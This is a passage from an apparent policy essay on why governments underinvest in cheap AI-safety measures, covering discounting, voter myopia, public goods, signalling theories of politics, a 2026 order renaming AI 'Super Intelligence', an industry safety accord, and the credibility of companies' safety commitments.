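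In practice, people do not discount at a constant rate either. In many experiments they discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A simple version values an amount *A* after a delay of *t* years at A / (1 + kt), where a larger *k* means more impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.25, and a precaution costs 60 million dollars and prevents a loss of 100 million four years later. A hyperbolic discounter refuses to take it today, because the cost counts in full and the benefit counts as only 50 million (100 / 2). Asked today to commit to taking the same precaution in ten years, that person weighs a cost of 17 million (60 / 3.5) against a benefit of 22 million (100 / 4.5) and agrees. When the ten years are up, the person refuses again. Someone who discounted at a constant rate would give the same answer each time. Hyperbolic discounting therefore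 predicts that people will sincerely plan to act and then postpone when the cost is due, which is a more specific prediction than neglect.

### Why prevention may not win votes

Facing voters every few years gives politicians a further reason to favour the present. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, summarises the argument from political science that voters will not reward spending today against a disaster half a century away, so a rational leader leaves the problem to the next leader. Politicians also delay unpopular measures on purpose. When Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan cut public pensions, they scheduled the deepest cuts to begin more than a decade later.

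Voters have trouble rewarding preventive laws because the benefits are both delayed and invisible. Suppose Congress passes a testing law in 2027 that prevents an AI-assisted attack in 2031. Companies complain about the cost before the 2028 election, and the benefit comes after it. Even in 2031, voters don't see the attack that was prevented, so they don't know to credit the politicians who passed the law.

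Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American elections. They combined presidential results from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties with records of federal spending and of damage from floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. They defined relief as spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness as spending in advance, for example on flood defences or earthquake planning.

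They then estimated how each kind of spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed nationwide swings, so that a county that always votes Republican or always floods would not distort the result. The estimates also account for the damage the county suffered and the party's previous vote there.

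When relief spending in a county rose from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every 27,000 dollars. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect on the vote, too small to distinguish from zero.

Yet preparedness paid off handsomely. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the two previous election cycles. Nationally, 1 percent more of that spending cost about 6.7 million dollars and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or 49.4 million dollars:

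49.4 million / 6.7 million ≈ 7.37 dollars saved for each dollar spent

Flood defences last longer than one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate their total benefit at about 15 dollars for each dollar spent on preparedness, assuming an interest rate of 4 percent and wear of 6 percent a year. The uncertainty is considerable, since the statistical error in their estimate for a single election cycle implies a range of roughly 1.60 to 13 dollars. Their estimate is also an average across projects, and further projects might achieve less if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones. Even so, the government's spending looks badly unbalanced. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness.

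Some evidence in the study suggests that voters are not impatient, although people often cite it as proof that they are. Relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spread over three years, as would be expected if voters did not care mainly about the recent past. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic only in the sense that they will not reward spending before a disaster has occurred. Jacobs and Matthews, whose own experiment is described below, reply that the comparison covers a difference of only about two years, which is too short to rule out impatience over decades.

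The form of the spending mattered more than its timing. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris. If voters mostly reward money they receive themselves, they are unlikely to reward AI precautions, however soon the benefits arrive.

### Do voters oppose prevention or fail to notice it?

Election results do not show whether voters dislike prevention or have never heard of it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked people directly. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

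Respondents then judged imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

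Survey respondents can favour prevention without having to pay taxes for it, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had called solely on preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of comparable referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and supporters may have waited for a favourable moment, such as the months after a flood. But these voters were approving real spending, up to 6 billion dollars in one case.

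The two studies can be reconciled. Voters read about prevention in a survey or on a ballot paper, but in an ordinary election hardly any of them know what the president spent on levees. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention, and politicians with that belief have little reason to advertise prevention. Evidence from Project Impact, a federal programme of the 1990s, is consistent with this explanation. The government gave 57 communities grants of 500,000 or 1 million dollars to prepare for disasters, and it involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that the president's party gained 1.9 percentage points more in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could account for this. The next administration cancelled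 the programme in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle, where Project Impact later got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

If voters support prevention when they notice it, politicians have more room to act on AI than the electoral theory implies. They would have to make the work visible, which is hard because successful prevention means that nothing happens. Incident reporting might help by giving politicians near misses to cite, but only if the reports are published.

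### Impatience or distrust?

People may also value a future benefit less because they doubt they will ever get it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that politicians abandon a policy. The policy then has a 77 percent chance of surviving 5 years (0.95^5) and a 13 percent chance of surviving 40 years (0.95^40). A voter with no impatience would treat its benefits much as if they were discounting them at 5 percent a year.

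In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate the two motives. In 2008 they showed Americans a short briefing on Social Security, the public pension system, which was expected to run short of money. Respondents read that without reform, people would eventually face tax rises and benefit cuts of 300 dollars a year each, and that a smaller tax rise and benefit cut now would prevent this. Some read that the crisis would come in 5 years and others that it would come in 40.

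Delay reduced support for the reform. Support was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was 5 years off, according to the researchers' summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013). But respondents do not seem to have been calculating present values. *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), a conference paper on the first 1,067 respondents, describes versions of the briefing that made the later benefit larger to compensate for the wait. The larger benefit made no detectable difference to how much the delay reduced support.

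Trust did make a difference. Among people who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, moving the benefit from 5 to 40 years away lowered willingness to pay by 18.4 points on a 100-point scale. Among everyone else, the delay had no detectable effect. The exact figures are doubtful because they come from the first wave, from one of three questions about trust, and from respondents who had read no assurance that the plan would work. But the full study supports the general finding. Assuring people that the reform was simple to carry out reduced the effect of delay, and Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that respondents cared less about the future as such or expected to die before the benefits came.

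Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested that last possibility on 2,405 people in Britain. They chose between pairs of imaginary policies that would save between 500 and 100,000 lives after various delays. They preferred earlier benefits, but their support did not drop especially sharply once the delay was long enough that they could expect to be dead. The number of lives mattered more than the timing, and people much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. People's patience in private life seems to be a limited guide to their support for long-term policies. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, found that it predicted support for a local investment with delayed benefits but not for more complicated long-term policies.

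If distrust is the main problem, the remedy is a commitment that politicians cannot easily drop. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when the law reserved the money for one purpose. US policy on AI has offered few commitments of that kind. The rules on DNA screening changed with the administration, and the federal plan for audits relies on companies' promises. Voters can reasonably doubt that such measures will last, and repeating how bad a catastrophe would be will not reassure them.

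### A benefit for the whole world

Even perfectly patient voters might spend too little if most of the benefit went to other people. Economists call something a public good when its provider cannot keep others from enjoying it. A lighthouse is the usual example, since every passing ship can use the light whether or not the ship's owner paid. Protection from a global catastrophe works the same way, on a much larger scale. Posner's *Catastrophe* and the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom both treat such protection as a good that governments have reason to undersupply.

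The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If a safety programme were worth 100 billion dollars to the world and everybody gained equally, Americans would receive about 4 billion. A US government that counted only its own citizens would refuse to pay 10 billion for it, although the world would gain ten times the cost. Each government may also hope that another will pay. This makes it a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed but each does better by leaving the cost to others.

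The shortfall is larger when later generations are counted. They have the most to lose from extinction, but, as Leigh notes in the Australian Treasury lecture, they cannot vote, buy insurance or pay the present generation to protect them. Their interests count only as far as people alive today choose to consider them. An international treaty can share costs among countries but cannot make future generations contribute.

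The record on AI only partly fits this argument. Free-riding should be worst among small jurisdictions, which receive the smallest share of the benefit. Yet California, which has about half a percent of the world's population and is home to several of the companies that bear the cost, legislated before Congress did. The European Union fits better, because most of the developers it can regulate are foreign and much of the cost would fall abroad. AI safety also does not need every country to contribute, at least at first. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so the United States could reduce much of the risk by itself, and it would receive a larger share of the benefit than almost any other country.

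### Is the present generation's stake enough?

The public-good argument explains why governments spend less than people worldwide would want, but not why they hesitate over measures that would be worth their cost to their own citizens. Calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones support large spending without counting future generations. Leigh reports that the baseline version of Jones's model justifies spending more than 8 percent of output a year.

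Discounting at ordinary rates does not change the answer either. At standard values, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills every American by one in 10,000 is worth 340 billion dollars. If the catastrophe would come in 24 years, that benefit is worth about 67 billion dollars today at a discount rate of 7 percent. A government would need a rate above 27 percent a year for the benefit to be worth less than a programme costing 1 billion dollars. If the catastrophe would come in 3 years, the rate would have to be about 600 percent. Some people discount small sums of their own money that steeply, but no official cost-benefit analysis uses rates close to these.

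Neglect of distant generations therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and may not be a large part of it. The electoral version of the argument is stronger, because a politician who expects no credit for prevention can ignore a benefit of any size. But it explains inaction on AI less well than inaction on levees, because taxpayers pay for levees, while AI companies would pay most of the cost of safety plans and incident reports. Few voters would notice that cost, so a politician who supported these measures should lose hardly any votes, even if they might win none.

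### How far away is the danger?

Leading forecasters disagree about whether advanced AI is a long-run matter. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gave what he calls "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

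The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, and the panel answered in April and May, months before the other forecasts. None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe, which could happen before such systems exist, for instance through a biological attack, or not at all.

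If the early forecasts are right, discounting explains very little of the delay. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a loss of 1 trillion dollars in 3 years still counts as 816 billion today. The danger could also arrive before the presidential election of November 2028. Politicians now in office would then have to answer for it, so anyone in Congress who believed the forecasts would have a selfish reason to hurry. Yet the strongest bill under discussion would delay most of its provisions for 18 months after passage, and Illinois's audits start only in 2028. These timetables suggest that legislators either doubt the early forecasts or have not planned around them.

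If the panel's medians are closer to the truth, the electoral explanation becomes much more plausible again. Five or six presidential elections would pass first, and hardly anyone now in office would face the consequences. The cheap measures would still be worthwhile under ordinary discounting, as the calculation for 24 years shows, but a politician could put them off for a long time without suffering for it.

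The lack of credit for prevention is a problem whether the danger is near or far away. If a law passed in 2027 stopped a disaster in 2028, voters would see only the law and the companies' complaints about it. But impatience can explain delay only among people who think the danger is far away, so how much delay it explains depends on whether voters and officials believe the forecasters who say it is close.

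## The view that politics rewards signals more than results

Politicians can get credit for the side they take even when they get none for preventing a disaster, and some economists and political scientists think politics mostly rewards taking sides. They argue that voters care less about whether a policy works than about what it shows about its supporters. If they are right, a precaution against AI risk could be cheap, effective and popular and still not be adopted, because voters would learn nothing they want to know about a politician who supported it.

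### What an action can prove

This argument uses a model of hiring from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which explains how employers can recognise productive workers before employing them. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker is worth 1. The employer can see workers' education but not their productivity. Each unit of education costs productive workers 0.5, because they find studying easier, and costs the others 1. If the employer pays 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else, a productive worker will spend 0.75 on education to earn 1 more. Another worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so will not. The employer can therefore use education to tell the two groups apart, even if it taught them nothing useful.

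Economists call such an action a costly signal. It shows something about the person who takes it because someone without that quality would find it too expensive. It works when:

cost to the sincere < reward for being believed < cost to the insincere

Suppose voters want a politician who is loyal to them and not to AI companies, and that being believed is worth 10 to a politician. A loyal politician loses 4 by refusing all donations from the industry, while a disloyal one, who was counting on the money, loses 14. Overall, the loyal politician would gain 6 by refusing and the disloyal one would lose 4, so only loyal politicians refuse, and voters can trust a refusal as a sign of loyalty. Either politician loses only 1 by giving a speech in favour of safe AI. Both would gain 9 overall if voters believed it, so both give it, and voters who thought half of all politicians were loyal still think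 so afterwards. The speech is cheap talk, a statement for which the speaker gives up the same amount whether or not it is true.

A gesture also has to be large enough to work as a signal. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* presents a later version of the model, in which the cost of education rises in proportion to its amount, at a different rate for each group. If the politicians in the example refused only half the donations, at a cost of 2 to the loyal one and 7 to the disloyal one, the disloyal one would still gain by copying the loyal one. A refusal distinguishes them only if it covers at least 71 percent of the money (10/14). A modest measure can therefore be worth less to a politician than a dramatic one, even if it would do more good. The compulsory "kill switch" and the ban on superintelligence that members of Congress proposed in 2026 fit this pattern, although their sponsors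 may have thought the danger was great enough to justify them.

A cheap measure that nobody opposes is the extreme case. Senators can support mandatory DNA screening at almost no political risk, whether or not they care about catastrophic risk, so voters learn nothing about either kind of senator from that support. But somebody has to draft the rule, find cosponsors and get it onto a crowded schedule. A senator with time for one bill would gain 6 from a contested bill and lose 1 from the uncontested one, whatever each would do for public safety.

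This would explain why nobody pushes such a rule, but not why anybody would vote against it. It also applies only where supporting a rule carries little political risk. A law on outside testing may cost the country little but lose its sponsor the goodwill of AI companies, in which case sponsoring it does show commitment. Of the five measures that advocates call cheap, DNA screening fits the argument best. Administrations of both parties favoured screening, but neither made it a general requirement. Announcing the policy won a little credit, and finishing it would have won hardly any more, though staff turnover and neglect might also explain the delay.

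The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument about quarrels on the internet, in an essay the New Statesman republished as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics* (2015). The animal rights group PETA had offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat, and the offer drew a lot of angry coverage. Alexander argues that the more controversial something is, the more people talk about it. Publicly believing an accusation that is obviously true "signals nothing", he writes, because even the other side would believe it, so people who want to show their commitment choose doubtful cases. If legislators behave like this, they will pay the least attention to measures that everyone accepts.

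### Hanson's account of politics

The economist Robin Hanson holds the most sweeping version of this view. *Politics isn't about Policy*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, opens with a list of claims in the same form, such as "Food isn't about Nutrition" and "Medicine isn't about Health". Hanson uses "X is not about Y" to mean that people usually give Y as the purpose of X, but some other purpose drives more of what they do. The claim therefore allows policy some influence on how people vote.

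Hanson's main example is the election of a class president at an American high school. Pupils take part eagerly, although they have little idea what policies a class president could affect. They are deciding which groups in the school will have higher status. If an athlete wins, athletes gain status. Hanson thinks national elections are much the same, and that "we care about policies mainly as clues to candidate character and affiliations". People support public health care so that the sick poor will feel cared for, and deregulation to show respect for business owners. Hanson also argues that so few people take an interest in reforms that would give governments better information because such reforms raise nobody's status.

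A more conventional economist would say that voters care about policy but cannot study every one, so they use a candidate's character to predict what the candidate will do in office. Hanson considers this explanation and rejects it, without offering much evidence beyond the example of the class president. If voters use character only to predict policy, those who learn a candidate's policies directly should lose interest in the candidate's friends and manner, whereas Hanson's view implies that they would stay interested.

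In *Political Signaling Theories*, Hanson gives an evolutionary explanation for this behaviour. Our ancestors argued and negotiated in groups of two to about a hundred people. In the largest groups, one person's words rarely changed the decision but did change what others thought of the speaker. A modern country is far larger, so the effect on reputation should matter even more. Admitting to this motive looks selfish, and Hanson thinks people evolved to deceive themselves into sincerely believing they are trying to improve policy. On this account, someone who says that AI should be safer is not lying, even if the main effect is to impress friends.

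Hanson then lists 14 things that political talk might show, including intelligence, knowledge of current issues, group membership, deference to a leader, and a bid for dominance, which succeeds if others adopt the speaker's new position. Hanson says it is much harder to judge which of these matter most. The theory is mainly about ordinary citizens, because Hanson thinks political scientists already explain politicians fairly well once they know how the public behaves.

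In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson later estimated that "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in a rich society can be traced to signalling. He gave the figure as a quick answer when asked for one, and it is not a measurement. His comments on the remedy are more useful. Hanson said that people push relatives to get medical treatment to show that they care, and pay little attention to whether it works, because neither the relatives nor anyone watching can tell. If the audience knew which treatments worked, people would have to show their concern by pushing for those.

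Hanson's reasoning also suggests a remedy for AI policy. Voters cannot tell an audit that would catch a dangerous model from one that would not, so a politician can satisfy them with either. Better public information about which measures work would make the effective ones more valuable to politicians, without requiring anyone to become less self-interested.

### Voters who cheer and politicians who avoid blame

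Several older theories also hold that politics is only loosely connected to results, but they disagree about why. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan developed the theory of expressive voting, in which people vote to show or affirm who they are, since a single vote almost never decides the result. If a candidate's victory would bring a voter 10,000 dollars and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in 10 million, the expected gain from voting for that candidate is a tenth of a cent. Even a slight pleasure in supporting the other side outweighs it. Brennan and Lomasky compare such voters to fans at a match, who cheer without expecting to change the score.

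Expressive voting differs from the signalling in Hanson's theory because it doesn't need an audience. A vote in a secret ballot is a poor way to impress anyone, but it can still be satisfying. The evidence for expressive voting is mixed. In a 2004 experiment by the economist Jean-Robert Tyran, participants voted on whether to tax everyone in the group and give the money to charity. The theory predicts that people will vote more generously when their own vote is less likely to decide the outcome. Tyran did not find this. Participants instead tended to vote yes when they expected others to.

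Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, attributes the problem to people's mistaken beliefs. In his theory of rational irrationality, a mistaken belief about trade or AI does the individual voter no harm, so people believe what they enjoy believing. Voters who were merely ignorant would make mistakes in all directions, many of which would cancel out, but irrational voters share the same mistakes and are confident about them. According to Caplan (Econlib, 2009), Hanson arrived at the university insisting on "a story without fools" for every political event, and Caplan persuaded him to give that up after a couple of years of argument.

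The political scientist David Mayhew looked at politicians instead of voters. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), he argued that members of Congress win votes by taking positions, which means making public statements their voters like, whether or not anything follows. One member out of 535 can rarely claim to have caused a national result but can always claim to have spoken up. Later research supports part of this. Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood found in 2012 that constituents responded more to the number of times a legislator announced money for the district than to the amount. Mayhew's account doesn't require hidden motives, because politicians say what voters reward, and the voters may care sincerely about policy but have no practical way to check it.

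Politicians may fear blame more than they hope for credit. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters punish losses more than they reward equal gains, so politicians prefer to keep an awkward issue off the agenda or hand the decision to someone else. If an official licensed 50 AI models and one caused harm, the official would get a great deal of blame for that one and no thanks for the other 49. If the company decides whether to release a model, the blame falls on the company. Hanson also thinks blame matters, and in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he adds that complicated policies are useful to politicians because they make it easier to separate credit from blame.

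In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Murray Edelman argued that governments often give the general public reassuring symbols and organised groups the material benefits. A law with a stern title that no agency enforces can satisfy both groups, because the public stops worrying and the industry carries on as before. This differs from Mayhew's theory, in which politicians want to be noticed, because Edelman's symbols succeed when people stop paying attention.

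These differences matter in practice, because each theory implies a different way to get a dull but effective safety rule adopted.

| Account | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Hanson's signalling | Voters can tell which measures work |
| Expressive voting | People enjoy supporting the cause |
| Rational irrationality | Mistaken beliefs cost the people who hold them |
| Position-taking | Voters reward politicians for speaking up on the issue |
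| Blame avoidance | Doing nothing becomes riskier for officials than acting |
| Symbolic politics | The public stays watchful after the announcement |

### The new name and the accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence. The same day, he and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Critics could easily call both symbolic, which makes them a convenient test of the view that politics rewards signals more than results.

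The order requires federal agencies to use the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms, according to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives keep their wording. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the reach of federal law. For now, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set. A spam filter would qualify. People who worry about catastrophe use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a future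 system far more capable than any human.

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" says the technology has outgrown the 70-year-old term "artificial intelligence", because today's systems help people achieve things that were previously impossible and do much more than imitate human intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

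The accord has more substance. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
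- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text allows that laws might eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Vice President Vance also said he preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

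If Hanson's theory is right, the new name is almost a textbook case of political signalling. It raises the standing of the people who build AI without changing anything they do. It also shows which side Trump is on, because an enthusiast can use it easily, while a president who wanted to restrain the industry would find it awkward to call every product "super". And because every agency has to adopt the president's word, the order resembles the bid for dominance on Hanson's list. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

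A simpler account, without hidden motives, is that the administration believes AI is good for the country and that the old name put people off, so it changed the name, much as a company might. If a friendlier name leads more people to use AI, the order has had a practical result. The reason Trump gave at the United Nations was already about image, so Hanson's idea of self-deception adds little.

The order is also weak evidence that symbols crowd out results, because renaming something takes little of officials' time and the White House obtained a safety accord on the same day. It is more telling that the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft legislation defining the new name, while the accord left safety legislation to an unspecified later date. A signalling theorist would expect those priorities, but a definition is far easier to draft than a law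 on audits, and an administration that dislikes regulation would have made the same choice on principle.

Blame avoidance explains the accord better than Hanson's theory does. The accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Doing nothing had become risky, but a mandatory regime would have made officials answerable for the next failure. The accord let them point to the companies' promises instead. On Edelman's account, the signing ceremony would also calm the public. The rival explanation is that a president needs Congress to impose a general duty to hire auditors, and Congress had passed nothing, so a promise from six companies was the fastest option.

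Later events give both sides a little support. In December the White House gave the companies deadlines, which suggests the accord was more than a ceremony, but it still set no penalties. Completed audits, published in enough detail for outsiders to find fault with them, would be hard to explain as symbolism.

### Gelman's criticism

Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, attacked how Hanson's theory describes people's beliefs. Hanson had written that conservatives favour low taxes so that hard workers can show off what they have earned, and that liberals favour gay marriage because they want society to respect gay people as much as straight people. Gelman thought these descriptions were so inaccurate that they hardly counted as caricatures, and he saw no evidence for them.

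Gelman suggests instead that people weigh the same things differently. Almost nobody in American politics wants a tax rate of zero or of 100 percent. Liberals give more weight to public services and conservatives to low taxes, so they favour different rates in between. If the same is true of AI, legislators who resist safety rules would be doing so because they value innovation more or think the danger is smaller, not to impress anyone.

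Hanson replied that the portraits were not meant to describe the reasons people consciously give, and had said from the start that he was not at all confident in them. In the discussion under the post, Gelman admitted that he was speculating too, but maintained that his speculations made more sense. One reader asked what new predictions either theory made, and Gelman offered none. Another asked whether trade-offs could explain why people's opinions on unrelated subjects go together. This question is harder for Gelman, because the trade-off between taxes and services has no bearing on what to think about marriage, yet opinions on the two are correlated. That would happen if people were showing which group they belong to, but also if they simply trusted their party on subjects they had not studied.

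Gelman's argument about the evidence is more convincing. But the trade-off account does not explain DNA screening well, because the rule involves so few trade-offs. A legislator would have to put almost no weight on preventing a pandemic to reject it on its merits, and hardly any legislators have rejected it.

### A theory that could fit anything

A more serious problem is that a signalling theory can explain almost any result after the event, because whoever applies it can choose whichever signal fits. On Hanson's own list, keeping to respectable opinions shows conformity, while expressing a new one is a bid for dominance. Interest in national politics shows attachment to the nation, while lack of interest shows a willingness to defer to whoever wins.

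The state laws on AI show how the signalling theory can be made to fit opposite outcomes. Published safety plans and incident reports are among the dullest measures available, and the theory seems to predict that politicians will ignore them, yet California, New York and Illinois adopted them. A defender can answer that the legislators were signalling their independence from the industry or from Washington. That may be true, but if the theory can explain both Congress's failure to pass such a law and the three states' success, neither is much evidence for it.

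Spence's model is stricter, which is its main advantage here. The theorist must say beforehand who the audience is, which quality the action is supposed to show, and why someone without that quality would lose too much by taking the action. For the state laws, that would mean checking whether the sponsors lost something, such as donations or endorsements, that less committed colleagues were unwilling to lose. Hanson suggests collecting general facts about politics and seeing which explanation accounts for them most simply, which is a much less demanding test.

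Research on public opinion also challenges this view. In 1983 the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two times in three, and more often on prominent issues. If politics had nothing to do with policy, the figure should have been closer to one in two. The result is some evidence against a literal reading of Hanson's title, though it does not prove that opinion caused the policy changes, since events can move voters and politicians together.

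A signalling theorist can accept most of this. A politician may pass the law voters ask for in order to look loyal to them, so policy will follow opinion wherever voters are watching. The signalling view then becomes the narrower claim that voters get laws that point in the direction they want, but not necessarily laws that work, because they can see the vote but not the enforcement. Page and Shapiro measured the direction of policy, not its effectiveness, so their study does not refute this claim. The narrower claim also fits AI policy better, since voluntary promises and delayed audits have been more common there than outright refusal.

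### What would count against it

The central claim, that politicians neglect measures nobody opposes, can be tested fairly directly. The House of Representatives passes most of the bills that become law under a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial measures. Many of these bills rename post offices or make small repairs to older laws, and members can boast to their constituents about passing them. Even so, lack of opposition plainly does not stop a bill from becoming law. Supporters of the theory need to show that uncontested bills with large national benefits do worse than contested ones, and nobody appears to have made that comparison for AI.

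A researcher could test the claim with public records by taking safety measures that specialists rate as about equally useful and counting the sponsors, hearings and speeches each one attracts. If DNA screening received as much effort as a kill switch, the claim would be wrong. A riskier test would use the timing of opposition. In Spence's model, a measure becomes more valuable to its supporters once supporting it requires some sacrifice, so a neglected proposal should gain committed sponsors after an industry group comes out against it. If opposition only slows such proposals, ordinary lobbying is a better explanation than signalling.

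Hanson's remedy can be tested too. Researchers could send voters in some districts clear ratings of which AI measures work, tell those voters' representatives, and leave other districts alone. Representatives with better-informed voters should then shift their effort towards the highly rated measures. If they did not change what they worked on, voters' ignorance would not be what keeps politicians from choosing effective policies.

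## The view that warnings about AI are not credible

Few legislators can check for themselves whether a new AI model is dangerous. They have to rely on people who say they know, and many of those people sell AI or campaign against it for a living. On this view, politicians have been slow to act partly because the people who warn of catastrophe usually behave as they might even if they did not believe their own warnings.

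Listeners may doubt that the speaker believes the warning, or they may think the speaker is sincere but mistaken. A speaker who accepts a personal loss to give the warning can remove much of the doubt about their sincerity, but little of the doubt about the warning's accuracy.

### Paying now or paying later

The standard account of how to make a message believable comes from research on conflicts between states. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two methods. A leader can sink costs by spending money upfront on something a less committed leader would not do, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking. Suppose that fighting would leave a leader 8 points worse off, and that backing down after a public threat would leave the leader 10 points worse off through lost support. The leader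 would then rather fight, so the rival has reason to believe the threat. Without the public threat, the leader would have lost nothing by backing down.

CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and divided the costs into four types.

| Method | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if the sender backs down | A public promise to test models |
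| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though the sender may earn the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret |

The CSET researchers praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, since Anthropic lost revenue by waiting. They were less impressed by the document on risks that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have already set off a rush.

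Anthropic held back a model again on 7 April 2026. As the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes, the company published 244 pages about Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release, and gave access only to selected technology partners so that they could improve their defences first. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but news that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, so a company that cared only about its image might have done the same. The strength of the signal depends on how much such a company would have lost, which outsiders cannot easily tell.

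Several developers have also tried to bind themselves with if-then commitments, which are promises to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show it has a particular dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that three leading companies had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and that sixteen had said they would have one by the 2025 AI summit in France. A promise binds a company only if outsiders can tell whether the company has broken it. Critics have accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment not to push AI capabilities forward, while more sympathetic observers say it is hard to distinguish a commitment from a statement of current intentions.

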